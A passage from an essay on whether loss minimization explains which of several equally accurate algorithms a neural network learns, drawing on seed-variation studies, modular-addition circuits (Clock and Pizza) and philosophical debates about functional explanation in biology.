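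Shape also matters in a more realistic case. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) analyses transformers that can get every training answer right either by a general method or by a shortcut that relies on positions in the sequence. The shortcut fails on test sequences that are arranged differently. If the training data are diverse enough, their diversity steers training to the general method, even though the shortcut would still get every training answer right.

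However, the shape of the loss function often isn't enough to explain where training ends. The runs from (0.8, 0) and (0, 0.8) had the same loss function but ended in different places. The method of descent matters too. *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017) notes that on a problem with many zero-loss solutions, coordinate descent, which adjusts one weight at a time, may reach a different solution from gradient descent. In the original two-weight example, gradient descent from zero ends at (0.5, 0.5). If we instead adjust *w*₁ alone until the loss stops falling, we end at (1, 0) without changing *w*₂.

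The objection from history is that A may have lowered the loss faster early on, even though B would have done just as well in the end. If the network comes to rely on A first, little error may remain to push it towards B. In the doubled example, the loss initially falls at a rate of 4 as *w*₁ increases and 2 as *w*₂ increases. By the time the error is gone, the first input contributes four times as much as the second, and the loss no longer has a slope that would correct the imbalance.

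A history of this kind can explain the contrast only if it specifies which changes lowered the loss. The loss curve, a graph of the loss at each step, is not enough. With steps of the size used above, the runs from (0.8, 0) and (0, 0.8) have the same loss at every step (0.04, 0.0144, 0.0052 and so on) but end at different weights. The run from (0.5, −0.3) has a different curve, starting at 0.64, but ends at the same weights as the run from (0.8, 0).

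An early lead in training can also explain less than it seems to. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) studies shortcuts that work for most, but not all, training examples. In one of its datasets, the task is to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. A small patch appears in the corner of 95 per cent of the low digits and only 5 per cent of the high ones, so a network can do well by looking for the patch. Lim and colleagues proved that linear networks learn such a shortcut faster than other features, and that the shortcut still has more influence on the output after training.

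The weights that minimize the average squared error favour the features of the larger groups of examples, provided that the examples within each group vary enough. The proof of this does not rely on how fast each feature is learned. Having more examples makes a feature both faster to learn and more influential at the end of training, so the shortcut's greater influence does not have to come from its head start. In this setting, a linear network that relied less on the shortcut would have had a higher loss. Premise 3 is therefore false here, and the final value of the loss can explain the result.

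A network can also stop using the strategy it learned first. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes transformers that first solved a task by using examples in the input, and later relied on a strategy that depends more on information stored in the weights. The early strategy emerged partly because it reduced the loss and partly because it lay close to the path towards the later one. The history of the loss therefore helps explain why the early strategy appeared, but it would have been a poor guide to which strategy the network would finally use.

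### Equal scores and different behaviour

Two studies from 2019 and 2020 made a strong case that training often produces networks that score equally well but work differently.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) took 100 copies of Google's language model BERT and trained each one further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies started with the same BERT weights. They differed only in the starting weights of a small classifier on top and in the order of the training examples. On new sentence pairs of the same kind as the training examples, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent.

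McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on sentence pairs that a model relying on shared words would get wrong. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", though the words are the same. On pairs like this, with subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent and averaged 19. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss surface has many equally attractive low points, so the choice among them is "essentially arbitrary". That seems right as far as the loss is concerned, but the differences between copies must come from the classifier's starting weights, the order of the examples, or both, since only these varied.

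The copies also shared a mistake. When the first sentence was passive, as in "The senators were helped by the managers", nearly all of them wrongly concluded that the senators had helped the managers, and no copy scored above 4 per cent. By premise 1, the random seed cannot explain why the copies made this mistake rather than avoiding it, because every copy made it, whatever its seed. The explanation must involve something they shared, such as the training data or BERT's original weights.

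A year later, D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same pattern in image recognition, medicine and language. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different models that do equally well on new data similar to the training data. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, varying only the seed. On ordinary photographs, the copies had an average accuracy of 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average was 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. The copies varied much less on other tests. On overly bright photographs, for instance, the standard deviation was 0.3 points.

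For language, D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times from different seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 separate times, which made 100 models for each task. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. All the models did this well, and their ratings had correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. The researchers then measured how strongly each model associated various professions with women. The correlation between these associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the model. Some models had learned to rely on gender stereotypes much more than others, and it was hard to tell which from how well they did on the similarity task.

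These results also count against the common explanation that models fail on unfamiliar data because the training data reward the wrong behaviour. D'Amour and colleagues point out that if this were the whole explanation, models with identical training should all have the same faults. The models did have the same faults on passive sentences, but not on sentences with subject and object exchanged.

Neither study shows an exact tie in training loss. Both compare accuracy or similar scores on new examples, and models with the same accuracy can have different losses because loss also depends on how confident the model is in each answer. The studies show that models that look equally good by the usual tests can work differently, which is close to what premise 3 requires but not the same.

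According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found in 2022 that McCoy's 100 copies fall into two groups on the loss surface. The copies that used sentence structure lie in one basin, a region of low loss, and those that relied on shared words lie in another. In the two-weight example, by contrast, all the solutions lie along a single trough. The loss surface was the same for every copy, so the basins help to explain why there were two groups, but not why a particular copy ended up in one of them.

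The seed can also matter in much larger models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three runs of further training on a model with 35 billion weights, using the same recipe but different seeds. The resulting models always reasoned in Greek, as intended, but failed to give their answer in the requested form 10, 41 and 3 per cent of the time. The runs may not have reached the same loss, however, and three runs are very few. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) shows the risk of relying on so few. When small networks trained on addition had to add longer numbers, the runs split into successes and failures, so an average over seeds could misrepresent a typical run.

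Some evidence suggests that chance matters less as models grow. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that language models trained with different seeds assigned to the next word or part of a word. The models became more alike early in training and then diverged. The larger ones later slowly became more alike again, but the smaller ones never did. But the models agreed more on common words than on rare ones, and models can agree on nearly all ordinary text while disagreeing on the unusual inputs that would distinguish two algorithms.

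The most detailed evidence on both loss and behaviour comes from Yang and Park's 278 copies of a small network. Copies with lower loss tended to do somewhat better on the later task, but loss accounted for only about 17 per cent of the variation in results. Fifteen copies reached an accuracy of at least 0.30 on the questions that mixed the two groups of cities. Only two of those fifteen were among the 27 copies with the lowest losses, about as many as we would expect from picking 27 copies at random.

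Yang and Park then suspected that the difference came from the network's representation of the cities, meaning the internal patterns of activity that stand for each city and its place on the map. They trained two copies that had done badly to match the internal patterns of one of the best copies, and continued this training while the two copies learned the new task. Their accuracy rose to 0.28 and 0.27. When Yang and Park instead trained them to imitate the best copy's outputs, accuracy stayed at about 0.07.

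This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because they changed the suspected cause and the result changed with it. It does not explain everything, since the copy that supplied the patterns had itself scored at least 0.40. It also does not explain why that copy formed a better representation. Yang and Park combined the starting weights of ten runs with one another's data orders. A run's original score did not predict how its starting weights would do with other data orders, or how its data order would do with other starting weights.

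## The same problem in explaining organs by their functions

Philosophers of biology ran into a similar problem in the 1950s. People often explain an organ by its function, saying for example that vertebrates have hearts because hearts circulate blood. But an artificial pump can circulate blood too, so this doesn't explain why vertebrates have hearts rather than some other kind of pump. Items that would perform the same function equally well are called functional equivalents. Philosophers have proposed several ways of dealing with them, and most of these suggest a way to defend explanations by loss.

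### Hempel's argument about the heart

Carl Hempel set out the problem in a 1959 essay, *The Logic of Functional Analysis*. According to *Functional Analysis* (Cummins, 1975), he began by asking what it means to say that the heartbeat's function is to circulate the blood. It can't just mean that the heartbeat causes circulation, because the heartbeat also makes sounds, and making sounds is not its function. Hempel answered that circulation, unlike the sounds, provides something the animal needs to work properly, namely a supply of nutrients and the removal of waste.

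He then tried to turn this into an explanation of why the animal has a heart:

1. The animal is working adequately in its surroundings.
2. It can work adequately there only if its blood circulates.
3. If it had a heart, its blood would circulate.
4. Therefore, it has a heart.

The first three statements may all be true, but the fourth doesn't follow from them. A heart would be enough for circulation, but so would an artificial pump. The three statements imply only that the animal has a heart or something equivalent.

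Hempel considered changing the third statement to say that the blood would circulate *only* if the animal had a heart. The conclusion would then follow, but the new statement is false, because surgeons have kept animals alive with artificial pumps. The explanation is therefore either invalid or has a false premise. As Cummins writes, "one cannot deduce hearts from circulation"; at best, we can deduce that something circulates the blood.

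Cummins does not think that leaving out functional equivalents is in itself much of a problem for an explanation. He thinks it became a serious problem for Hempel because Hempel took explaining something to mean deducing it. Fewer philosophers now hold that view, but the problem returns whenever the foil is a functional equivalent. For example, the fact that hearts circulate blood does not explain why an animal has a heart rather than an artificial pump.

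### Nagel's fuller description

Ernest Nagel (1961) accepted the stronger version of the argument and tried to make its premise true by describing the organism more fully. On his account, saying that chlorophyll's function is to enable photosynthesis means that plants, with their actual organization and environment, can photosynthesize only if they have chlorophyll. As far as anyone knew, this was true of green plants. Nagel was interested in actual living systems, even if other ways of capturing light might be conceivable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* points out that this does not work for the example of the heart, because some actual living systems contain artificial hearts.

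Cummins gives another example that doesn't depend on surgery, which a defender of Nagel could dismiss as not a normal circumstance. The function of his left kidney is to remove waste from his blood, but if he lost it, his right kidney would do the job. The left kidney is therefore not necessary, even in a healthy person. If a single kidney had no such function in someone who has two, then scientists who knew only about the left kidney would have been wrong in everything they said about its function.

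We could keep adding facts to the description, such as that the right kidney has failed, until only one possibility remains. But then it is the added facts that rule out the alternatives.

### Rivals that existed

Many philosophers now define a trait's function as whatever the trait did in the past that led selection to favour it. Garson, who defends a version of this theory, gives the example of zebra stripes, which seem to deter biting flies. Striped zebras left more offspring than stripeless ones because flies bothered them less, and this is part of why zebras have stripes today. An effect of stripes can help explain why zebras have them because the stripes of earlier zebras had the same effect, which influenced which zebras reproduced.

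This kind of explanation has a definite foil. Selection explains why zebras have stripes rather than the plain coats of their past rivals. It does not have to explain why they have stripes rather than any other conceivable protection against flies. The explanation also meets Lipton's difference condition, since of the two coats, only the striped one deterred flies.

In *Functional explanation and the problem of functional equivalence*, DiFrisco (2017) argues that the problem still remains. To explain why a trait is common by citing its function, we would have to explain why that trait is common rather than an equivalent one. Suppose some zebras had once had spots that deterred flies as well as stripes do. Selection for deterring flies would have favoured both patterns over plain coats, but it would not have favoured stripes over spots. If no spotted zebra ever lived, selection can't have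 eliminated spots, and we would have to look for the reason in the mutations that happened to occur. DiFrisco proposes combining explanations by adaptation with explanations by design, which avoids most of the problem but leaves functions with much less to explain.

### Cummins and the accidental sundial

Cummins rejects the assumption that functions explain why organs are there. Sometimes a function does explain why a thing is there, as with the upright part of a sundial, which someone put in place because it would cast a shadow. But if a stone fell from a ruined building and stuck in a mosaic floor, and local people later used its shadow to tell the time, that use wouldn't explain how the stone got there. Cummins thinks hearts and chlorophyll are like the fallen stone, because nobody put them where they are. He thinks the heart's function instead explains how an animal circulates its blood.

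If a plant is photosynthesizing, biologists can infer that it contains chlorophyll, because they have no other good explanation of how the plant photosynthesizes. Cummins points out that this inference gives them a reason to believe the chlorophyll is there but does not explain why it is there.

Cummins also rejects the appeal to natural selection. An organism has its traits because of the genetic plan it inherited, and mutations change those plans whether or not the change is useful. Selection can remove bad plans from a population, but it cannot alter a plan. As evidence, he cites the contractile vacuole, which expels excess water from single-celled organisms in fresh water. Some marine species also have one, though they have no excess water to expel, and he thinks its presence almost certainly has the same explanation in both groups. This is weaker evidence than he suggests, since the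 marine species could have inherited the vacuole from freshwater ancestors that needed it.

### Sober and Neander on individuals and populations

In 1984, Elliott Sober similarly argued that natural selection can explain why a trait became common in a population, but not why any particular organism has it. Witteveen (2019), in *Natural Selection and Contrastive Explanation*, defends this view with the example of Rose, who strongly prefers partners with blue eyes. Her preference explains why all her partners have had blue eyes rather than brown ones. It does not explain why her current partner, Thom, has blue eyes, because he would have had them whatever she preferred.

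Karen Neander disagreed with Sober. Rose chooses among people who already exist, but natural selection also affects which organisms are born. Neander argued that when selection builds up a complex trait over many generations, it can help explain why an individual has that trait. If selection had favoured a different trait, the individual might have had different parents and inherited that trait instead.

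The usual reply is that an organism with different parents would have been a different organism. In *What selection can and cannot explain*, Helgeson (2013) states Sober's claim that selection cannot explain why an organism has its traits "rather than the very same individual having different traits". Witteveen adds that if Neander's side rejects this view of identity, they would also have to say which other parents an organism could have had, and show that a change in selection could have caused it to be born to those parents.

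Later critics have tried to do without the claim about parents. Bence Nanay argued that, when resources are limited, an organism's mother may have survived only because her brother, who lacked her useful trait, died. The uncle's death would then help explain why the organism has the trait. Witteveen replies that if the mother had died young, the organism would not have existed, but asking why it has one trait rather than another presupposes that it exists.

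Sober's defenders test a supposed cause by asking whether the foil would have occurred if the cause had been different. Jonathan Birch objected to this test with the example of a dark moth with dark parents, in a place where pale moths die before they can breed. If the parents had carried the gene for pale wings, they would have had no pale offspring, because they would have died before breeding. The test therefore seems to make the parents' genes irrelevant to the moth's colour, which is absurd. Witteveen again answers that the question presupposes that the moth exists, and if it exists and has pale genes, it is pale.

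Witteveen seems right about the presupposition, which is the kind van Fraassen described. Garson also sides with Sober, but he doubts that the dispute matters much for functions, because biologists who study stripes want to know why zebras in general have them.

### Gills rather than lungs

Some biological explanations that mention functions compare an organ with an alternative rather than explain its origin. *Design Explanation* (Wouters, 2007) discusses why fish breathe with gills rather than lungs. Biologists answer by comparing real fish with imaginary fish that use lungs to breathe water. Air contains about 30 times as much oxygen as water, and water is more than 800 times as dense as air, so a fish has to move a lot of heavy fluid to get enough oxygen. Gills have a very large, thin surface, and water passes over them in one direction. Lungs have a smaller surface and a weaker pump,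 and they would waste effort drawing water in and pushing it out again. On land, lungs work better because gills would collapse under their own weight and dry out.

Wouters calls this a design explanation. It shows that a fish could not live by breathing water through lungs, but it does not explain how fish came to have gills. It works only when one design is better than the other. It cannot explain why our bones are white rather than purple, for example, because purple bones would work just as well. Wouters also notes that being able to stay alive is only one of the limits on what organisms can be like. A body of that design must also be able to develop, and evolution must be able to reach the design from earlier forms.

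### A circuit that lowers loss

Researchers sometimes find a circuit in a trained network, which is a group of connected units that does a particular job. Suppose they find one that checks for proper nesting in a network trained on the parenthesis task, and someone says the circuit exists because it lowers loss. This explanation has the same form as Hempel's explanation of the heart. The network has low loss, it could have low loss only if something in it separated the true training strings from the false ones, and this circuit would separate them. But it does not follow that the network has this circuit, because a circuit for Equal-Count would separate them too.

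Nagel's approach works better for networks than for animals, because a complete record of a training run can rule out every result but one. Such a record, however, goes beyond explaining the result by loss minimization.

Cummins allows that functions can explain the parts of artifacts, such as his sundial, and a network is an artifact. But the programmers did not choose the circuit or put it there, and may not even know it exists, so in that respect it is more like the fallen stone. Unlike photosynthesis, which is good evidence for chlorophyll, low loss is not even good evidence for this particular circuit, because Equal-Count would explain the low loss just as well.

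A design explanation can show why the network follows Nested rather than a rule that accepts `()))`, but not why it follows Nested rather than Equal-Count, just as it can't show why bones are white rather than purple. Wouters's other limits also have counterparts in training. The network's architecture must be able to carry out the algorithm, and gradient descent must be able to reach it from the starting weights. We can't determine either from the algorithm's final loss.

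The reply that appeals to actual rivals is weaker for a single training run than for zebras, because a single run has no population of competing networks, which Garson's theory requires. In his account, the members of a population use common resources and so affect one another's chances of surviving, reproducing or lasting. He added this condition partly to answer an objection about rocks on a beach. The soft rocks wear away and the hard ones remain, but nobody thinks a rock's hardness has the function of resisting erosion.

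Training many networks does not by itself create such a population. McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies of BERT did not affect one another, like rocks that erode separately. If a developer kept only the copy with the lowest loss, that choice would resemble Rose's choice of partners. It would explain why the network in use has low loss, but not how it came to work as it does.

Circuits within a single network may still compete with one another. Garson thinks things can acquire functions without reproducing. His examples include neurons that outlast other neurons because of what they do, and habits learned by trial and error, such as a baby's especially piercing cry that brings its father more reliably. Circuits could acquire functions in a similar way by competing for the remaining error, as the two inputs did in the doubled example.

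But this helps only if the rival circuit had at least begun to form. If nothing like Equal-Count developed during the run, training did not select Nested over it, just as natural selection did not favour stripes over spots that no zebra had. If both circuits developed and only one lasted, the explanation would have to be some difference between them, such as how quickly each reduced the error.

Training also differs from evolution in a way that makes explanations by loss look better. Cummins and Sober both rely on the fact that selection does not change an individual's inherited plan, but gradient descent does change an individual network. The same network could have ended up with different weights under a different loss function, so there is no puzzle about whether it would still have been the same individual. In this respect, training is more like an animal's learning than like the evolution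 of its species.

"This circuit exists because it lowers loss" can therefore be a true causal explanation of one network, even if Cummins is right that "this heart exists because it pumps blood" is not one for an individual animal. But it only explains why the network has this circuit rather than a less accurate arrangement, such as the one it started with. It doesn't explain why the network has this circuit rather than another that would do the same job. Experimenters can rerun training with a different seed to see how often a different circuit develops, whereas biologists cannot rerun the evolution of vertebrates to see how often it would produce a different kind of pump.

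## Whether the two algorithms are really different and really equal

We can't count how often training produces a different circuit until we know when two circuits count as different. The question "Why A rather than B?" already assumes that A and B are different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a definition by Belnap and Steel, under which a question presupposes whatever must be true for it to have a true answer. For example, "Who was President of the USA in 1978?" presupposes that the country had exactly one President that year. Anyone who thinks it had two should correct the question instead of answering it.

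Van Fraassen pointed out that a why-question presupposes that its foil is false. If A and B are one algorithm under two names, a network that learned A also learned B, so the foil is true and there is no contrast to explain. The argument about loss also requires A and B to have equal loss. If B's loss was higher, "because A has low loss" may be a good answer.

Nested and Equal-Count pass both tests because Li and colleagues designed the task that way. Researchers can be less sure when they have to discover the algorithms inside trained networks.

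### Clock and Pizza

The best-known case is modular addition, where sums wrap around as on a clock, so that 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour dial. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add on a dial of 59 numbers, from 0 to 58. They used 80 per cent of the 3,481 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing.

Both reported algorithms start by placing the numbers around a circle. The number *a* goes at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/59 and the whole number *k* sets the spacing between neighbours.

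Clock, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had described earlier, adds the two angles. This requires multiplying coordinates, because cos(*u* + *v*) = cos *u* cos *v* − sin *u* sin *v*. The result is a point on the circle at the angle *w*(*a* + *b*). The network then gives each candidate answer *c* a score:

Clock score = cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The score is highest when *c* is the correct sum.

Pizza finds the midpoint between the two numbers' positions. The midpoint lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre at the angle *w*(*a* + *b*)/2, so the line depends only on the sum. (Such lines divide the circle into slices.) The network then uses absolute values to get from this half-angle to the full one, at least approximately, and the score is:

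Pizza score = |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. On a 12-hour dial, 1 and 3 are 60 degrees apart, so the factor is cos 30°, or 0.87. But 1 and 7 are opposite, so their midpoint is the centre and every candidate scores zero. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, so the midpoint can't distinguish 1 + 7 = 8 from 2 + 8 = 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but the factor can still fall to about 0.03. The networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

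Zhong and colleagues used two measurements to tell the algorithms apart. One of them, gradient symmetricity, compares how a score responds to small changes in the position of *a* with how it responds to small changes in the position of *b*. It is the average cosine similarity of the two gradients, so it equals 1 if they always point the same way. The gradients should match in Pizza, which uses only the sum of the two positions, but generally not in Clock, which multiplies one number's coordinates by the other's.

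Distance irrelevance measures how little the correct answer's score depends on the difference *a* − *b*. It is the standard deviation of that score among pairs with the same difference, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. It should be low for Pizza, because its extra factor depends on *a* − *b*, and higher for Clock.

The two main example networks differed in their attention, the part of a transformer that controls how much each position in the input draws on the others. Model B had ordinary attention, which makes multiplication possible. Model A had fixed attention, which gave every position equal weight.

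| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | fixed | learned |
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy using only the three main circles | 91.4% | 100% |
| Algorithm, according to Zhong and colleagues | Pizza | Clock |

For individual circles in Model A, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the model's scores and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent.

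Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with intermediate amounts of attention and found a fairly sharp transition from Pizza to Clock as attention increased. The transition happened at higher levels of attention in wider networks, and after several tries the researchers found a very wide network that used Pizza even with full attention. Some networks seemed to use Clock on some circles and Pizza on others. Only about a third of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles.

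### One algorithm or two

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that Clock and Pizza are two ways of carrying out the same algorithm. This algorithm resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, several numbers from 0 to 90 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only the number 10 does both.

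The exact theorem doesn't help with 59, because 59 is prime. But McCracken and colleagues found that neurons tuned to one spacing respond to a group of answers that are neighbours on the circle for that spacing. Each circle narrows down the possible answers, and several together identify the right one. The researchers compare this to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a network of links. It is the same algorithm whether a programmer stores the waiting items in a queue or a linked list. They accept that the circuits carrying out the steps can be very different.

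A second paper from the same group disputes the lower-level difference too. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. They looked at all the first-layer neurons tuned to the same spacing together, instead of one at a time. To a good approximation, the input to each such neuron is

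cos(*wa* + φ) + cos(*wb* + ψ)

where φ and ψ are fixed shifts that can vary from neuron to neuron. If φ = ψ in every neuron, the group as a whole carries just two quantities, cos *wa* + cos *wb* and sin *wa* + sin *wb*. These are the coordinates of Pizza's midpoint, doubled, and over all pairs of numbers they fill a disc. If the shifts are independent, the group carries the positions of *a* and *b* separately, and the pairs lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Neither case gives Clock's circle, on which a point's position depends only on the sum.

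Both downloaded networks had a disc, and two dimensions accounted for over 99 per cent of the variation in each. After studying hundreds more networks, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

They did find a torus in simpler networks without attention that receive the two numbers' representations side by side, and a disc in similar networks that add the representations first. The architecture explains this contrast well. When a network adds the representations first, the same weights apply to both numbers, so the two shifts have to be equal. A network that receives them side by side has separate weights for each number, which allows the shifts to differ. This difference in weights is the kind that Lipton's condition requires, and loss plays no part in the explanation.

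The evidence against Clock is strong for the first layer, but it does not show that Models A and B work the same way throughout. Zhong and colleagues measured a large difference in how the two networks' scores behave, and that difference remains even if both networks contain the same disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues call networks with fixed and learned attention nearly the same, but their results for gradient symmetricity are hard to reconcile with this. On their measure of the distance between two sets of networks, fixed and learned attention are 0.78 apart, while fixed attention and the side-by-side networks are 1.35 apart. They also found some neurons in the learned-attention networks that respond directly to *a* + *b*, as Clock would require. Learned attention seems to add a little of what Clock describes to a network that mostly works with a disc.

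A high distance irrelevance is therefore evidence against Pizza but not proof of Clock. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) reports values from 0.976 to 0.990 in its modular-addition networks and rightly rules out Pizza. Those networks receive the two numbers side by side, so on Moisescu-Pareja's account they should have a torus.

### The level of description a question needs

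Whether Models A and B use the same algorithm depends on how closely we look.

| What we compare | Models A and B |
|---|---|
| Answers to all 3,481 sums | same |
| Combining several circles to single out the answer | same |
| Shape of the first-layer representation | same (a disc) |
| How the scores depend on *a* − *b* | different |
| Individual weights | different |

Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no single definition of sameness works, even for ordinary programs. They discuss Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. For 48 and 18, taking remainders gives 12, then 6, then 0, so the answer is 6. We can also repeatedly subtract the smaller number from the larger, which takes more steps but needs no division. Euclid described the subtraction version, but "Euclid's algorithm" now usually means the division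 version. A programmer who cares about speed has reason to treat the two versions as different algorithms, even though a mathematician might treat them as one because they share the same underlying idea.

Algorithms can also differ by degree. Quicksort sorts a list by picking one value and splitting the list into smaller and larger items. A common variant picks the median of three values. Using five or seven values instead hardly seems to make it a new algorithm. But if we keep adding values until we use the whole list, finding the median is almost as much work as sorting, and few people would still call it quicksort. It is similarly hard to draw a line between Clock and Pizza when some networks mix the two.

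In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) treat sameness as a matter of degree. They wrote six procedures for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four procedures sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. They built 100 transformers for each procedure, all at least 96 per cent accurate, and compared the networks' internal representations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the different sorting procedures averaged 0.43 in similarity to one another, but only 0.01 to the counting procedures. The comparison distinguished the six procedures and also grouped them into the two families, without using a description of either.

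One commenter on *Visible loss landscape basins don't correspond to distinct algorithms*, a forum post about modular addition, argues for a much stricter standard, under which two networks run the same algorithm only if they share their intermediate representations as well as their outputs. By that standard, adding any small piece of circuitry creates a new algorithm, and a network goes through dozens of algorithms in one training run. At the other extreme, *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) counts the Clock and Pizza study among several with the same finding, that networks arrange numbers in a circle.

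Comparing answers on new inputs is a simpler test that can distinguish Nested from Equal-Count, but it can't distinguish algorithms that always give the same answers, like the different methods of adding 36 and 59. The networks that Zhong and colleagues compared answered every test sum correctly. If they also got the training sums right, they agree on every pair of numbers. To tell them apart, we have to look at the scores, or interfere with the networks and see what breaks.

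Disagreement does not always show a difference in algorithm either. Sager and colleagues trained networks to add modulo 31, where sums wrap around as on a clock. Standard training concentrated the calculation in the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first layer. When they rescaled the gradients so that every neuron in that layer received a gradient of the same size, the calculation spread over the equivalent of about 254. Test accuracy was 99.8 per cent in the standard networks and 97.6 per cent in the spread-out ones, or about one error and nine errors in 384 test sums. The two kinds of network must therefore disagree on some sums, yet Sager and colleagues found the same circle-based algorithm in both.

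The difference still matters for pruning and retraining. Sager and colleagues could remove 62 per cent of the neurons from a concentrated network before its accuracy fell below 90 per cent, but only 20 per cent from a spread-out one. When they retrained both kinds on subtraction, the concentrated networks needed 640 passes through the data and the spread-out ones needed 1,540. Most of that advantage came from neurons that the networks had left almost unused when doing addition.

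The purpose of a question therefore determines how finely to distinguish A from B. Someone who wants to know why a network accepts `))((` only needs to distinguish rules by the strings they accept. Someone who wants to know why a network learned subtraction quickly has to distinguish circuits, because the slow networks learned the same algorithm. A researcher who wants to apply an explanation of one network to another needs to know whether their representations match. "Why did Model B learn Clock rather than Pizza?" has a false premise if it is about the shape of the first layer, because Model B has the same disc as Model A. "Why do Model B's scores depend so little on the distance between the two numbers?" is a sound question, and the learned attention is a plausible part of the answer.

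### Four ways to be equally good

The other presupposition is that A and B are equally good. This could mean any of four things.

- They have equal accuracy, so they are right equally often.
- They have equal training loss.
- They have equal loss on the whole distribution, meaning the average over every input that training might have drawn.
- They have equal penalized loss, which is the training loss plus a penalty for something else, usually large weights.

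Two networks with the same accuracy can have different losses, because loss also depends on confidence. Even if their training losses are equal, their losses on the whole distribution can differ, because a network that has memorized its training examples may fail on all the others.

The relevant loss for premise 3 is the one that gradient descent reduces, which is the training loss plus any penalty. Gradient descent doesn't use examples outside the training data, so lower loss on those examples cannot itself have led training to A.

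| Study | Closest match between networks | What did not match or remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| McCoy and colleagues | 83.6 to 84.8% accuracy on new sentence pairs | training loss |
| D'Amour and colleagues | accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points | training loss |
| Li and colleagues | at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings | training loss |
| Yang and Park | final losses within 5% | an exact tie |
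| Zhong and colleagues | 100% accuracy on test sums | training loss |
| Sager and colleagues | training loss of about 0.040 and similar overall weight size, both within a few per cent | test accuracy, 99.8% and 97.6% |

None of these studies shows two trained networks with exactly equal training loss. Nested and Equal-Count, as rules applied with full confidence, do tie exactly on both the training data and the whole distribution, because the data-generating process never produces a string like `))((`. But a network with finite weights always gives the wrong label a little probability, so its loss is never quite zero, and two trained networks will almost never have exactly the same loss.

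Clock and Pizza may not perform equally well even as formulas. On a single circle, Pizza's extra factor is about 0.64 on average, so the correct answer scores lower than under Clock. A Pizza network could compensate by scaling up its scores, but that generally takes larger weights, and Zhong and colleagues trained with strong weight decay, which penalizes large weights. They do not compare the losses of the two kinds of network. For one simpler network that uses Pizza, they report a loss of about 0.0000006, which leaves very little room for improvement.

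If the two algorithms' losses are only nearly equal, the argument is no longer a strict deduction. The small difference could explain why training led to A, but only if training responded to it, for instance by moving from B to A along a path on which the loss kept falling. Two trained networks may differ slightly in loss even though training never responded to that difference. In Yang and Park's experiment, for example, the remaining differences in loss accounted for little of the variation in later results.

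### Adding a penalty

A penalty can break a tie completely, as the two-weight example shows. Suppose we add weight decay of strength 0.1, so that training lowers

(*w*₁ + *w*₂ − 1)² + 0.1(*w*₁² + *w*₂²)

There is now a single best setting, at about (0.476, 0.476), and with small enough steps gradient descent approaches it from any start. The old solutions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) both have a penalized loss of 0.082, compared with 0.048 at the new optimum. The penalized loss is therefore a good explanation of why a long training run ended with equal weights rather than at (0.9, 0.1). The original loss can't explain this, because it is higher at the new optimum (about 0.002) than at (0.9, 0.1), where it is zero.

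The starting point still matters if training is short. With steps of the same size as before, each step reduces the gap between the weights by 2 per cent. A run from (0.8, 0) reaches about (0.74, 0.21) after 20 steps. By then the output has reached its final value of 0.95, but two thirds of the original gap remains. The gap takes about 200 steps to fall to 0.01.

The form of the penalty matters too. If we penalize the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares, using 0.1(|*w*₁| + |*w*₂|), the best output is again 0.95, but any two nonnegative weights that add up to 0.95 are equally good. The starting point then determines which pair a run reaches. For example, a run from (0.8, 0) ends at (0.875, 0.075).

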